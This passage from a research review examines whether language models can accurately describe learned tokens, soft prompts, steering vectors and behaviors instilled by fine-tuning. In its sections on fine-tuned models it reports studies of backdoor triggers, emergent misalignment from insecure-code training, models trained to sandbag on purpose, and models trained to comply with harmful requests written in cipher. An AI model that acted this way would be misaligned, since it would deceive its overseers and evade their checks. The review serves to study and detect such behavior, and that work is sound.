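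The translator's mistakes tend to resemble its training tasks. Given a soft prompt for rating sentences on a scale from "terrible" to "great", it described sorting tweets into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. Given one for separating subjective from objective sentences, it named the two categories correctly but added that the texts were Amazon reviews of food products. Both descriptions are fluent, and a reader who didn't know the task couldn't tell which details came from the soft prompt.

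Kongsomjit and colleagues compared the translator's texts with a generic prompt that contains no information about the task, and 84% of the texts did at least as well. This shows most of the texts are of some use, but it doesn't show that the translator needed each particular soft prompt to write them. A stricter comparison would give the translator the soft prompt for a different task and check whether the resulting text works less well on the original task.

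### The same recipe without the vectors

The vision-language researchers did make this kind of comparison by running their describe-and-condense procedure with and without the trained vectors. The table gives average detection scores, from 0 to 100, on 20 data sets with ten annotated training images each. The model had the vectors at test time only in the last row.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
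| Names and handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| Instruction condensed from descriptions made **without** the vectors | 12.2 |
| Instruction condensed from descriptions made **with** the vectors | 12.5 |
| The trained vectors themselves | 14.7 |

The condensed instruction in the fourth row, obtained by asking the model about its trained vectors, closes 44% of the gap between the object names (the default) and the trained vectors (the target). The same procedure closes 36% of the gap without the vectors, so they account for only 8 of the 44 points. Without that comparison, the fourth row would look like good evidence that the model can explain what its vectors mean, because the instruction beats handwritten ones and scores 12.5, the same as DetPO, a dedicated method for searching for good detection prompts.

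This is because the model could also see the training images, and an ordinary model that looks at ten pictures of a machine part and describes them carefully can write a helpful instruction without any special vectors. The condensed instructions for Gemma's tokens have the same problem and lack this control.

Even the remaining difference of 0.3 is uncertain. The vectors improved the instruction on ten data sets, by an average of 1.9 points, and worsened it on the other ten, by 1.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers found that repeated runs differ by 20 to 28%, so they advise treating differences below about one point on a data set as ties. The largest gain, 4.1 points, was on aerial images, where the model's ordinary score was low. The vectors may have a real effect there, but a single run isn't enough to confirm it.

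The written instruction also lost information that the vectors kept. When the researchers used both with a newer Qwen model without retraining, the vectors did better than the written instruction on 18 of the 20 data sets. This may be surprising, because any model can process English, whereas trained vectors depend on the model that learned them.

In a separate arithmetic test without images, the researchers found that a model could not interpret a soft prompt on its own but could reliably describe it when the question kept the context in which the vectors had been trained. Keeping that context, as the questions to Gemma did, makes an answer more likely. But it also gives the model other sources of information again, such as the images or the behavior itself, so comparing its answers with those it gives without the vectors becomes more important.

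### Models trained to explain

If models explain unreliably without training, an obvious remedy is to train them to explain. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEVerbalizer* for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features, each represented by a vector. They add one of these vectors to the activity at a chosen layer and train the later layers to write an explanation of the feature. They used Google's Gemma 3 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, the largest model in any of the studies in this section.

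Larger models' explanations agreed more often with reference explanations. With 12,000 training examples and a vector from a fairly early layer, they agreed for 15% of a set of well-documented features in the 1-billion-parameter model, 35% in the 4-billion model and 49% in the 27-billion model. Agreement was much lower for the latest layers tested, at 20% for the largest model. The references are imperfect too, because language models wrote them from texts that activate each feature strongly. As Meng and colleagues note, agreement with them doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, and a model trained on such references could also learn their typical mistakes.

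Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained a general skill of learning new words. Their method, Minnow, gives a model several sentences in which a placeholder token replaces a word, such as "ski", and trains it to write another sentence that uses the word. It repeats this with thousands of words but always the same placeholder, so the placeholder's vector can't store the meaning of any one word, and the model has to work out each meaning from the sentences it is given. Wang and colleagues report that this training improved the definitions Llama-3 8B gave for new words, although they mostly had not trained it on definitions. They changed only the vectors Llama uses to read and write the placeholder and a separator token. Llama therefore practiced writing its new token as well as reading it, unlike Mistral with ~kidmode.

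## Fine-tuned models that describe their own trained behavior

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe what its training taught it, even though no training example contained a description. This ability is closely related to self-verbalization, but it occurs in models whose weights have changed. Researchers call the broader ability out-of-context reasoning, in which a model answers a question using information that is spread over many training documents and absent from the prompt. When the information concerns the model's own behavior, they call it behavioral self-awareness. This work began before the experiments on self-verbalization, and some of it includes controls that those experiments lacked.

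### A city known only by a number

The closest precedent for a learned word is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave five large cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between the labeled cities and known ones. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document gave its real name. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't guess from its neighbors, and added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so it couldn't match one it had memorized.

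When the models were then asked which city the label "City 50337" stood for, an average of 56% of their usable answers were right over ten training runs. The models could also use the city's identity to answer a question about its food. Asked to pick a common food of City 50337 from five dishes, the other four from neighboring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

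As in neologism learning, thousands of training examples showed how a label behaves without defining it. But unlike Gemma, GPT-3.5 got a hint from its system prompt, which was the same in training and testing. The prompt stated that a GPS company had given cities coded IDs and that the model could look up their real names. GPT-3.5 therefore only had to work out which city the label meant.

The hidden city's fame also mattered. When the city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A model's description tends toward what it already associates with a subject, and it can give a familiar meaning in place of a similar but little-known one.

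The same researchers trained models on input-output examples from 19 arithmetic functions, each named by six random letters, then asked the models to define the functions in Python. The models could define most, but not all, of the simple functions. They defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and *x* + 5 almost never. For *x* + 5 they often wrote *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, which is the right type of function with the wrong constant.

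The function names sometimes affected the answers. When a name began with "py", the model might reply with the kind of text Python displays for a function object, apparently because the letters suggested Python. Gemma's tokens have no spelling, but the traces of "single" and "accurate" in its synonyms are a similar problem. In both cases, something about the label other than its training examples affects the description.

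Treutlein and colleagues included a baseline, which the plug-in evaluation lacked. To test whether the models tied "*x* + 14" to one function name, they asked for definitions of the other names and measured how often the models still gave "*x* + 14". They did the same with the cities, because a model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city. The models gave the right answers more often for the right labels. A description that a model gives for every label would have failed this test, even if it was true of one of them.

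In one experiment, models were trained on outputs from a mixture of two functions with no name attached to either. They scored poorly, though above the baseline, at choosing the correct pair from a list. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name may help a model store what it has learned, but it isn't strictly necessary. In another experiment, models trained on single flips of biased coins learned a stronger bias than the data contained. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they put the probability above 90%. An accurate description of what such a model learned would be wrong about its training data, so it matters whether a description is scored against the token or against the examples. Scoring free-form answers against the learned bias instead of the bias in the data raised GPT-4's scores and lowered GPT-3.5's, so the experiment didn't settle which bias the models were reporting.

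For the cities, models given up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, instead of being trained on them, did no better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the models work out the hidden fact during training, since they seem unable to do so while answering.

### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and co-workers studied facts about the model rather than facts about the world, such as the identity of a city. They trained models to behave in a certain way and then asked them about that behavior. The table shows their three designs.

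| Design | What the model practices | Sample question afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Taking a gamble, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over a smaller certain one | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" |
| Insecure code | Writing programs with security flaws | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" |
| Make Me Say | Leading a conversation partner to say a target word, without using the word or letting the partner guess it | Which of ten listed words do you want the user to say? |

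Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three with open models from Google and Alibaba. They fine-tuned the models using LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices) in all layers. The models described their trained behavior correctly in 100% of answers for risky choices, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for the word game with the target words "ring" and "spring", respectively.

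These scores are far above what Gemma's synonyms achieved, but the questions were much less demanding. Most questions in the first two designs call for one word or a number. In one, the model is told that it has a trained habit in choosing between two lotteries and is asked what the habit is, so it only has to pick between two obvious answers. The word game has more open-ended questions, such as requests for a dictionary definition of the target word or a film title containing it. Defining "ring" correctly is closer to what Gemma had to do, but Bozoukov and colleagues report a single figure for all the questions about each word, so it is unclear how the models did on the harder ones.

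The risk question has another weakness. "Risk or safety?" is the same kind of choice between a risky and a safe option that the model was trained on. A model that picks whichever option sounds riskier will answer "risk" without describing itself. The code experiment is stronger evidence on this point, despite its lower score, because writing a flawed program and using the word "insecure" are very different tasks.

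Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked models' descriptions of their own behavior as training changed that behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 before any fine-tuning.

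| Fine-tuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it. The code models support this conclusion best. The trivia models are harder to interpret, for the same reason as Gemma's wrong-answer token. If a model has learned to answer questions wrongly, and the right answer to "good or evil?" is "good", it will say "evil". Retraining on correct answers should then restore "good" even if the model still behaves badly. The results roughly fit this prediction, since self-rated harmfulness fell by 0.48 and measured harmfulness by only 0.28. The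 two scales are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored harmfulness by the worst of ten replies to each prompt, but the corrected trivia models still gave many harmful replies while rating themselves nearly harmless.

### Open questions and a missing control

The results look much weaker when models have to describe a behavior in their own words without being told the topic. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many models to have one known behavior each, such as always choosing the cheapest home or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the right behavior less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller. The behaviors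 differ from those Betley and colleagues tested, so the question format can't explain the whole difference, but a question that names the topic and offers two answers is a much easier test.

To improve on this, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter on hundreds of these models together, so that adding it to any of them would make the model report its own behavior. With it, the 14-billion-parameter model's reports were correct 77.3% of the time on behaviors absent from the adapter's training. Much smaller additions also helped. A single trained vector added at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent.

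That vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain a description of any particular behavior. If it helps a model name its own trained behavior, the information must come from the model's changed weights. This is better evidence of where a description comes from than anything in the Gemma study, where the reader or summarizer could have supplied the meaning.

However, the reports are not reliable. When a model has none of the trained behaviors, the adapter tends to report behaviors from its own training set, much as the soft-prompt translator described earlier fell back on familiar tasks. For two models trained to hide their abilities by underperforming on purpose, 33% of the adapter's reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its reports on other misbehaving models that did not do this. The reports can also be incomplete. Models trained to comply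 with harmful requests written in cipher reported their willingness to comply but not the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages, not in the text the models learned to write.

A control from work on ordinary models would help here. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations from six companies to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The table gives the average correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

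| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

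In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a model's answer about itself was no better than its answer about AI in general, and slightly worse than what other models said about themselves. This doesn't contradict the findings on fine-tuned models, because the models tested had not been fine-tuned into a distinctive habit, and on some tests nearly all models behave alike, so there was little to learn about any one of them. But the same method can check those findings, by asking the fine-tuned model the same question about someone else. If a model trained to take gambles also says that AI assistants in general, or most people, prefer risk, its answer about itself shows a changed view of risk rather than self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues report no such comparison.

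### Changed weights and one new vector

Fine-tuned models and learned tokens need different baselines when researchers test their descriptions. Fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to the prompt that asks for the description, so a researcher needs the original model as a baseline. For a learned token, the baseline can be the same question with the token removed.

Freezing the model also keeps a learned token's meaning from changing once the token has been trained. By contrast, when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior to make them better at predicting it, the training changed that behavior too, and the tuned models partly described how they had behaved before.

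Questions about a model's own behavior also differ in subject from questions about a new word. Companies train their assistants to present themselves as safe and helpful, so a model already has an answer to a question such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and fine-tuning has to overcome it. Blandfort and Pawar found a bias of this kind when models predicted rates of harmful behavior, with predictions for themselves 0.15 lower than for a generic agent on a scale from 0 to 1. A model has no such ready-made answer about a new word, but some of the questions put to Gemma asked what tone "I" would use, which may have brought this bias back.

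Fine-tuning usually changes millions of numbers, while learning a token changes a few thousand. Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside the network suggest that the two differ less than these counts imply. A large difference would give the fine-tuned model much more room to store a representation of itself, so its descriptions of its own behavior might come from a different mechanism than descriptions of a learned token.

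### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a vector of activity for each token, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers can also add a vector of their own, called a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind Minnow, found that fine-tuning can change the activity in much the same way as adding a steering vector.

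They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the risk, city and function tasks with a LoRA adapter in a single layer, and then recorded what the adapter added to the activity at 40 token positions. Half of these came from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, which has nothing to do with the tasks. To compare the additions, they used cosine similarity:

$$
\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}
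$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. For almost every pair of vectors the adapter added, it was close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore added vectors along roughly the same line almost everywhere, even in a text about a naval battle, although its rank of 64 gave it 64 independent directions to use.

The researchers then removed the adapter and added only that one direction. The model still answered the out-of-context questions, though less well and less consistently. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without fine-tuning the model. On the risk, city and function tasks, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better.

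Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and the word game and reduced the adapter to rank 1. A rank-1 adapter has a simple form. If *x* is the input to a layer with weights *W*, the layer's output becomes

$$
h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b
$$

Here *a* and *b* are trained vectors and α is a fixed scale. The product *a* · *x* is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of *b*. If that number hardly varies, the adapter is a steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behavior.

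| Task | Adapter in all layers | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A single vector is enough to produce most of the self-description in every task. Self-description drops most in the word game, and Bozoukov and colleagues suggest this may be because manipulating a conversation is more complicated than preferring risk. Their rank-1 scores are slightly inflated because they report the best layer for each task.

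They also asked whether the different tasks share a single "self-awareness" direction. They trained one copy of a Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. Vectors found by the same method had cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, so they were almost at right angles. They conclude that each task has its own representation.

The similarities alone are weak support for that conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same arithmetic function five times from different random starting points, and those vectors also had low similarity to each other, although they all taught the model that function. Vectors for two tasks could therefore have low similarity even if the model used them in the same way. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed the part of the risk vector that points along the code vector, but this check adds little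 evidence because that part was already very small.

Swapping the vectors is a better test. With the risk vector in place of the code vector, only 18% to 22% of answers about code described the code habit, compared with about 85% with the right vector. With the code vector in place of the risk vector, 10% or 11% of answers about risk were right, compared with 100%. Like the earlier swapped-description control, this shows that a vector doesn't make a model report any habit at all. The swapped results also give a rough baseline for the scores in the table, because the paper doesn't give results for the models without any training. These comparisons did not include the word game.

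### How one vector could change both the behavior and the description

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept, such as risk, and uses that representation for many purposes. In their account, training finds a vector that pushes the model's activity toward the representation. This shifts everything in the model that depends on it, including its behavior on tasks that were not in the training data.

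For the risk task, the steps might be as follows.

1. The model reads a choice between a sure reward and a gamble. Training rewards the gamble, and the easiest way to favor it in every example is to add a vector that points toward the model's existing representation of risk.
2. With this vector in place, options that the model associates with risk become more likely, so it takes the gamble.
3. Someone asks, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The same vector is still there. The last layer scores each possible next word by multiplying the activity by a vector for that word, and the added vector raises the score of "risk" and lowers that of "safety".
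4. The model answers "risk".

To illustrate the third step, suppose the original model scores "safety" two points above "risk". If these are the only two options, "risk" has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*²), or about 12%. If the vector adds 2.5 to the score for "risk" and subtracts 1.5 from the score for "safety", "risk" ends up two points ahead and its probability rises to about 88%. The vector causes this change without the model examining its choices and summarizing them.

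On this account, the vector separately changes the model's choices and the words it uses to describe them. The description is true because the model's existing concept of risk connects gambles with the word "risk", as it does for people. Where a concept and its word are less closely connected, the behavior can change without the description changing, or the description can be wrong.

There is direct evidence for the third step in the risk task. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which calculates the words a vector would favor if passed directly to the model's last layer. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, but also "clarinet". A vector that favors "cautious" on its own could easily produce an accurate self-description.

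The other tasks work less directly. For the label that stood for Tokyo, the favored fragments included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which mean nothing in this context. Later layers must turn this vector into something that works like "Tokyo", which the model can then use both to estimate distances and to name the city. Here too, the model doesn't name the city by reviewing the distances, but calling the name a mere side effect seems less fair, because both answers depend on the vector standing for the right city.

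One failed experiment shows that learning a behavior doesn't automatically enable a model to describe it. In a version of the risk task, the model had to choose the gamble only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, a design known as a backdoor. Models trained with either adapters or single vectors did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. It is surprising that a constant vector can produce conditional behavior; Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes the model attend to the trigger when there is one. Although the models had learned the behavior, they did worse than the original model when the researchers asked them about the backdoor.

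### Would the same apply to a learned token?

A token's embedding is also a vector that training adjusts, and it enters the same stream of activity, only earlier. The change that training makes to the starting word's embedding could therefore act as a steering vector, applied whenever the prompt contains the token. If so, "Give me a ~flattery answer" would push Gemma toward its existing representation of flattery, and that push would produce both its compliments and its warm words about its own tone. This is a hypothesis, and none of the neologism studies discussed here has looked for such a push inside the model.

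The city and function tasks of Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They added the trained vector only at the label, such as "City 12345", and not throughout the prompt. For the function 3*x* + 2, the best place for the adapter was layer 2, close to the input, and vectors added at the label in early layers also worked. A vector added only at a label in an early layer is close to a learned embedding. But the label also kept its ordinary embeddings, and the tasks taught facts about a city or a function rather than a way of answering.

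If the hypothesis holds, it would explain why two tokens in the Gemma results, both trained on single-sentence answers, had almost the same effect but received entirely different synonyms. Wang and colleagues' vectors also varied from run to run while doing the same job. They differed greatly from the obvious candidate, obtained by subtracting the model's activity for the label from its activity for the real name, although that vector also worked in early layers. Many vectors can apparently cause the same behavior, and nothing in the training requires the one it finds to lie near the word a person would choose.

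Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing how a token such as ~short and the word "concise" change Gemma's activity in later layers. They could also use the token to describe someone else's answer instead of requesting a short one, for example by telling Gemma that a teacher gave a student a ~short answer and asking how long the teacher spoke. If Gemma replied at length that the teacher had said only a sentence, the vector would have a meaning that Gemma can apply to others, and Gemma's description of the token would be more than a side effect of its own brevity.

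### Naming a concept placed in the activity

Other research skips training and puts a known concept directly into the model's activations. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an "injected thought" and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported a thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how this works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts.

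The study separates detection, which is reporting an injection when there is one and not otherwise, from identification, which is naming the concept. To measure identification alone, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and the start of a sentence saying what the thought was about, then let the model finish the sentence.

Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting that a vector was added. If a vector for bread enters the activity near the last layers, it raises the score of "bread" and the model may simply write it, as in the third step of the risk example. Detection needs more, because nothing in a vector for bread means "something has been added". The researchers traced detection to a set of features that normally favor the answer "no". Many kinds of injected vectors suppress these features. When the researchers reset the features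 to their usual activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while the rate of naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The two abilities also peak at different depths of the network.

Detecting injected thoughts depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, an open model with published versions from every stage, false alarms dropped to almost zero only after DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The study also suggests that models can detect and name injected concepts better than they do by default. Adding one trained vector at an earlier layer raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts and its rate of naming concepts by 22, with no false alarms.

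Gemma's questionnaire about learned tokens corresponds to the identification test. Gemma only had to continue each reply from a supplied opening, so it never had to decide whether the token was unusual or whether it had anything to report. Naming an injected concept is also easier than naming a learned one, because the injected vector comes from a concept the model already has a word for, while training can produce a vector that isn't close to any obvious word.

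Qwen tends to treat a new token as a typing error, which may be the opposite case. "Typing error" is wrong as a definition, but it is a reasonable response to an input unlike any word the model had seen. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a similar result from Lederman and Mahowald, whose models could often detect a change in their activity but then made up what it was.

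## When a learned word has a description, and what a working description shows

Whether a model can put a learned vector into words depends partly on whether any words fit it. Words fit the seven simple concepts taught to Gemma because each began as an English instruction. A concept that comes from a machine may not have a fitting description. Hu and colleagues prove that one exists for a class of cases in which a model wrote the training data while following a written prompt that researchers then removed.

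### Why a prompt fits its own data best

Suppose that a model with parameters θ₀ answers queries *x* under a system prompt *s*\*. Someone who has only the queries and the answers *y* tries other system prompts *s* on the same model and measures how probable each one makes the answers. The expected loss for a prompt is

$$
\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*)}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\big]
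$$

Ordinary fine-tuning would keep the prompt and change the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and only the input changes, as in neologism learning. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*\*) inside the average splits the loss into two terms:

$$
\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)
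$$

*H* is the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the original prompt. It doesn't depend on *s*. The other term is the KL divergence, the measure that Melamed and colleagues used to compare garbled prompts with ordinary ones. With a fixed list of possible answers *i*, and probabilities *P* under the original prompt and *Q* under a candidate, it is the sum

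$$
D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}
$$

This sum is never negative, and the original prompt makes it 0, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss.

To see this with numbers, suppose that a query has only two possible answers, "7" and "8", and that a prompt about loving cats leads the model to answer "7" 60% of the time. For a candidate prompt under which the two answers are equally likely, the KL divergence is

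$$
0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.109 - 0.089 = 0.020
$$

The table adds a candidate that makes "7" too common.

| Prompt | Probability of "7" | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Candidate A | 50% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| Candidate B | 80% | 0.673 | 0.105 | 0.778 |

This step also holds when *s* is not text, so a trained vector can't have a lower expected loss than the original prompt either. For the five AxBench topics in the Gemma study, Gemma itself wrote the examples from an English description, so that description should fit them about as well as any vector could. The published grades are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 2, four of the five tokens scored within 0.03 points of the answers to the description, and the payments token scored lower.

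### Only one prompt, in theory

In this example, another prompt that also led the model to answer "7" exactly 60% of the time would do as well as the original. To show that the original is the only best prompt, Hu and colleagues need a guarantee that different prompts never produce the same probabilities. They build on a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The proof has three steps.

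1. The model's output is a real-analytic function of its parameters, which means that a power series describes it around every point. This holds if the model's internal activation functions are themselves real-analytic, as common ones such as GELU are.
2. The outputs for two different prompts therefore coincide either for every setting of the parameters or only for a set of settings so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. One setting that gives the two prompts different outputs rules out the first possibility, and it is possible to construct one.
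3. Training that starts from random parameters and takes a finite number of gradient steps also has probability zero of ending in the thin set.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved this for the model's last internal vector, and Hu and colleagues extended it to the probabilities of the next token.

The result applies to exact strings rather than meanings, so "You love cats." and "You love cats!" are different prompts, and only one of them can be the best. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the difference between two prompts. With 10,000 answers in the example above, the total loss for candidate A would exceed the original's by about 201, give or take 20 from chance, so we could easily rule out candidate A. For a prompt that led the model to answer "7" 60.1% of the time, the expected difference would be about 0.02 and the chance variation about 0.2, so we couldn't tell that prompt from the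 original.

A nearly perfect fit also doesn't guarantee a similar text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) warns that an input constructed to approximate a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all. The gibberish strings described earlier, which fit the number lists quite well, are an example. But Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers trained systems that could often recover a prompt from a model's output probabilities.

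### Assumptions that real training breaks

The proof assumes an idealized data set. The table compares the proof's assumptions with the lists of numbers that Hu and colleagues used and with the training pairs for the seven simple Gemma concepts.

| Assumption | Number lists | Simple Gemma concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | 10,000 lists | 2,100 pairs per concept |
| The model being fitted wrote the answers | Yes | No, a stronger model wrote them |
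| The model chose words from its full range of probabilities | No, Qwen's default settings exclude unlikely tokens and penalize repetition | The settings are unknown |
| Nobody discarded any answers | No, researchers removed badly formatted lists | The study describes no filtering |
| The loss depends only on the probability of the answers | Yes | No, APO-up also uses rejected answers |
| Parameters are exact real numbers | No, computers round them | No, computers round them |

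Some of these departures can change which prompt fits best. If the model in the example always wrote its more probable answer, every answer in the data would be "7". The loss would then be 0.51 for the original prompt and 0.22 for candidate B, which exaggerates the preference for "7". A search on such data would favor a stronger version of the original instruction. Qwen's settings are milder because they keep up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, but they create the same kind of bias.

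For preference data, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result. They consider a variant of DPO that assigns each pair a probability that the chosen answer is better. If researchers calculate these probabilities with the hidden prompt, that prompt minimizes the loss, though other prompts may do equally well. Ordinary DPO treats every chosen answer as certainly better, but in the sycophancy and misalignment data sets the calculated probabilities would average only about 0.73, so the proof applies only loosely to the actual experiments. Hu and colleagues give no result for APO-up.

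The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the simple Gemma concepts. The text that best reproduces the data in Gemma may differ from the original instructions, and it might also need an instruction to imitate the stronger model's style.

### A concept that no prompt produced

Hewitt and colleagues used no such instruction for the token "likely", which stands for answers that have a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer does. They sampled answers from Gemini repeatedly and kept those whose average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's. That margin is only about 3% per character, but it compounds. A 500-character answer that meets it exactly is about three million times as probable as a reference answer of the same length.

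They trained this token together with two others, one for short answers and one for answers with many numbers. Some examples combined the concepts, such as a request for a "numerical, likely" answer. The likely token was much harder to train than the others, so the researchers gave the examples for it alone ten times the usual weight. They then measured how often Gemma's answers to new questions met each criterion.

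| Request to Gemma | Short | Many numbers | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Short token | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Numerical token | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Likely and numerical tokens | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| Five examples of likely answers, no token | 47% | 26% | 28% |

The likely token easily beat the examples, but the short token did slightly better, though the researchers didn't intend it for this purpose. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that Gemma learned part of the meaning of "likely" from short answers that also met the likely criterion. The training data contain 289 pairs listed as both short and likely, and 176 listed only as likely.

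They deny that the likely token simply shortens answers, because only 4% of Gemma's answers were short when it was asked for answers that were both likely and numerical. This is weak evidence, because only 24% of those answers were likely, so Gemma mostly failed to give likely answers when it didn't shorten them.

Hewitt and colleagues do not report asking Gemma what this token means. Their synonym lists, questionnaire transcripts and condensed instructions cover only the seven simple concepts, so we don't know whether Gemma would have called the token "short", described something else or invented an answer.

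A good description may not exist. The concept has a short definition in English, "answers that Gemini finds more probable than the reference", but this gives Gemma little to act on, because Gemma can't look up Gemini's probabilities. A useful description would name the features that make an answer probable for Gemini, such as its phrasing or layout. There may be a few such features or hundreds of slight tendencies. Some prompt must fit the examples best, because only finitely many prompts are short enough for the model to read. But no prompt produced these examples, so even the best one may have a KL divergence far from 0, and it might be long or unreadable.

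The same difficulty can arise for any trained vector. Vectors vary continuously but texts are discrete, so most vectors match no text exactly. When one prompt can't capture the effects of the data, Hu and colleagues propose recovering several, each describing a different part of the data.

### From the same effect to the same meaning

Suppose a model does write a description, and the description works. We need five premises to infer that the description reports the token's meaning.

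1. With the token in its prompt, the model shows a certain behavior.
2. When someone asks what the token means, the model writes a description.
3. With the description in the token's place, the model shows the same behavior.
4. Two inputs that cause the same behavior have the same meaning for the model.
5. A model that answers a question about a token with a text of the same meaning is reporting what the token means to it.

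Plug-in evaluation tests only the third premise, and only in a weak form, where "the same behavior" means a similar average on one measure. The fourth premise is false under that definition. Many texts can shorten an answer, and a request for random characters can make Gemma's answers as wrong as the wrong-answer token does. If Gemma had described the likely token as "short", that description would probably have passed the evaluation too, although it leaves out Gemini's probabilities.

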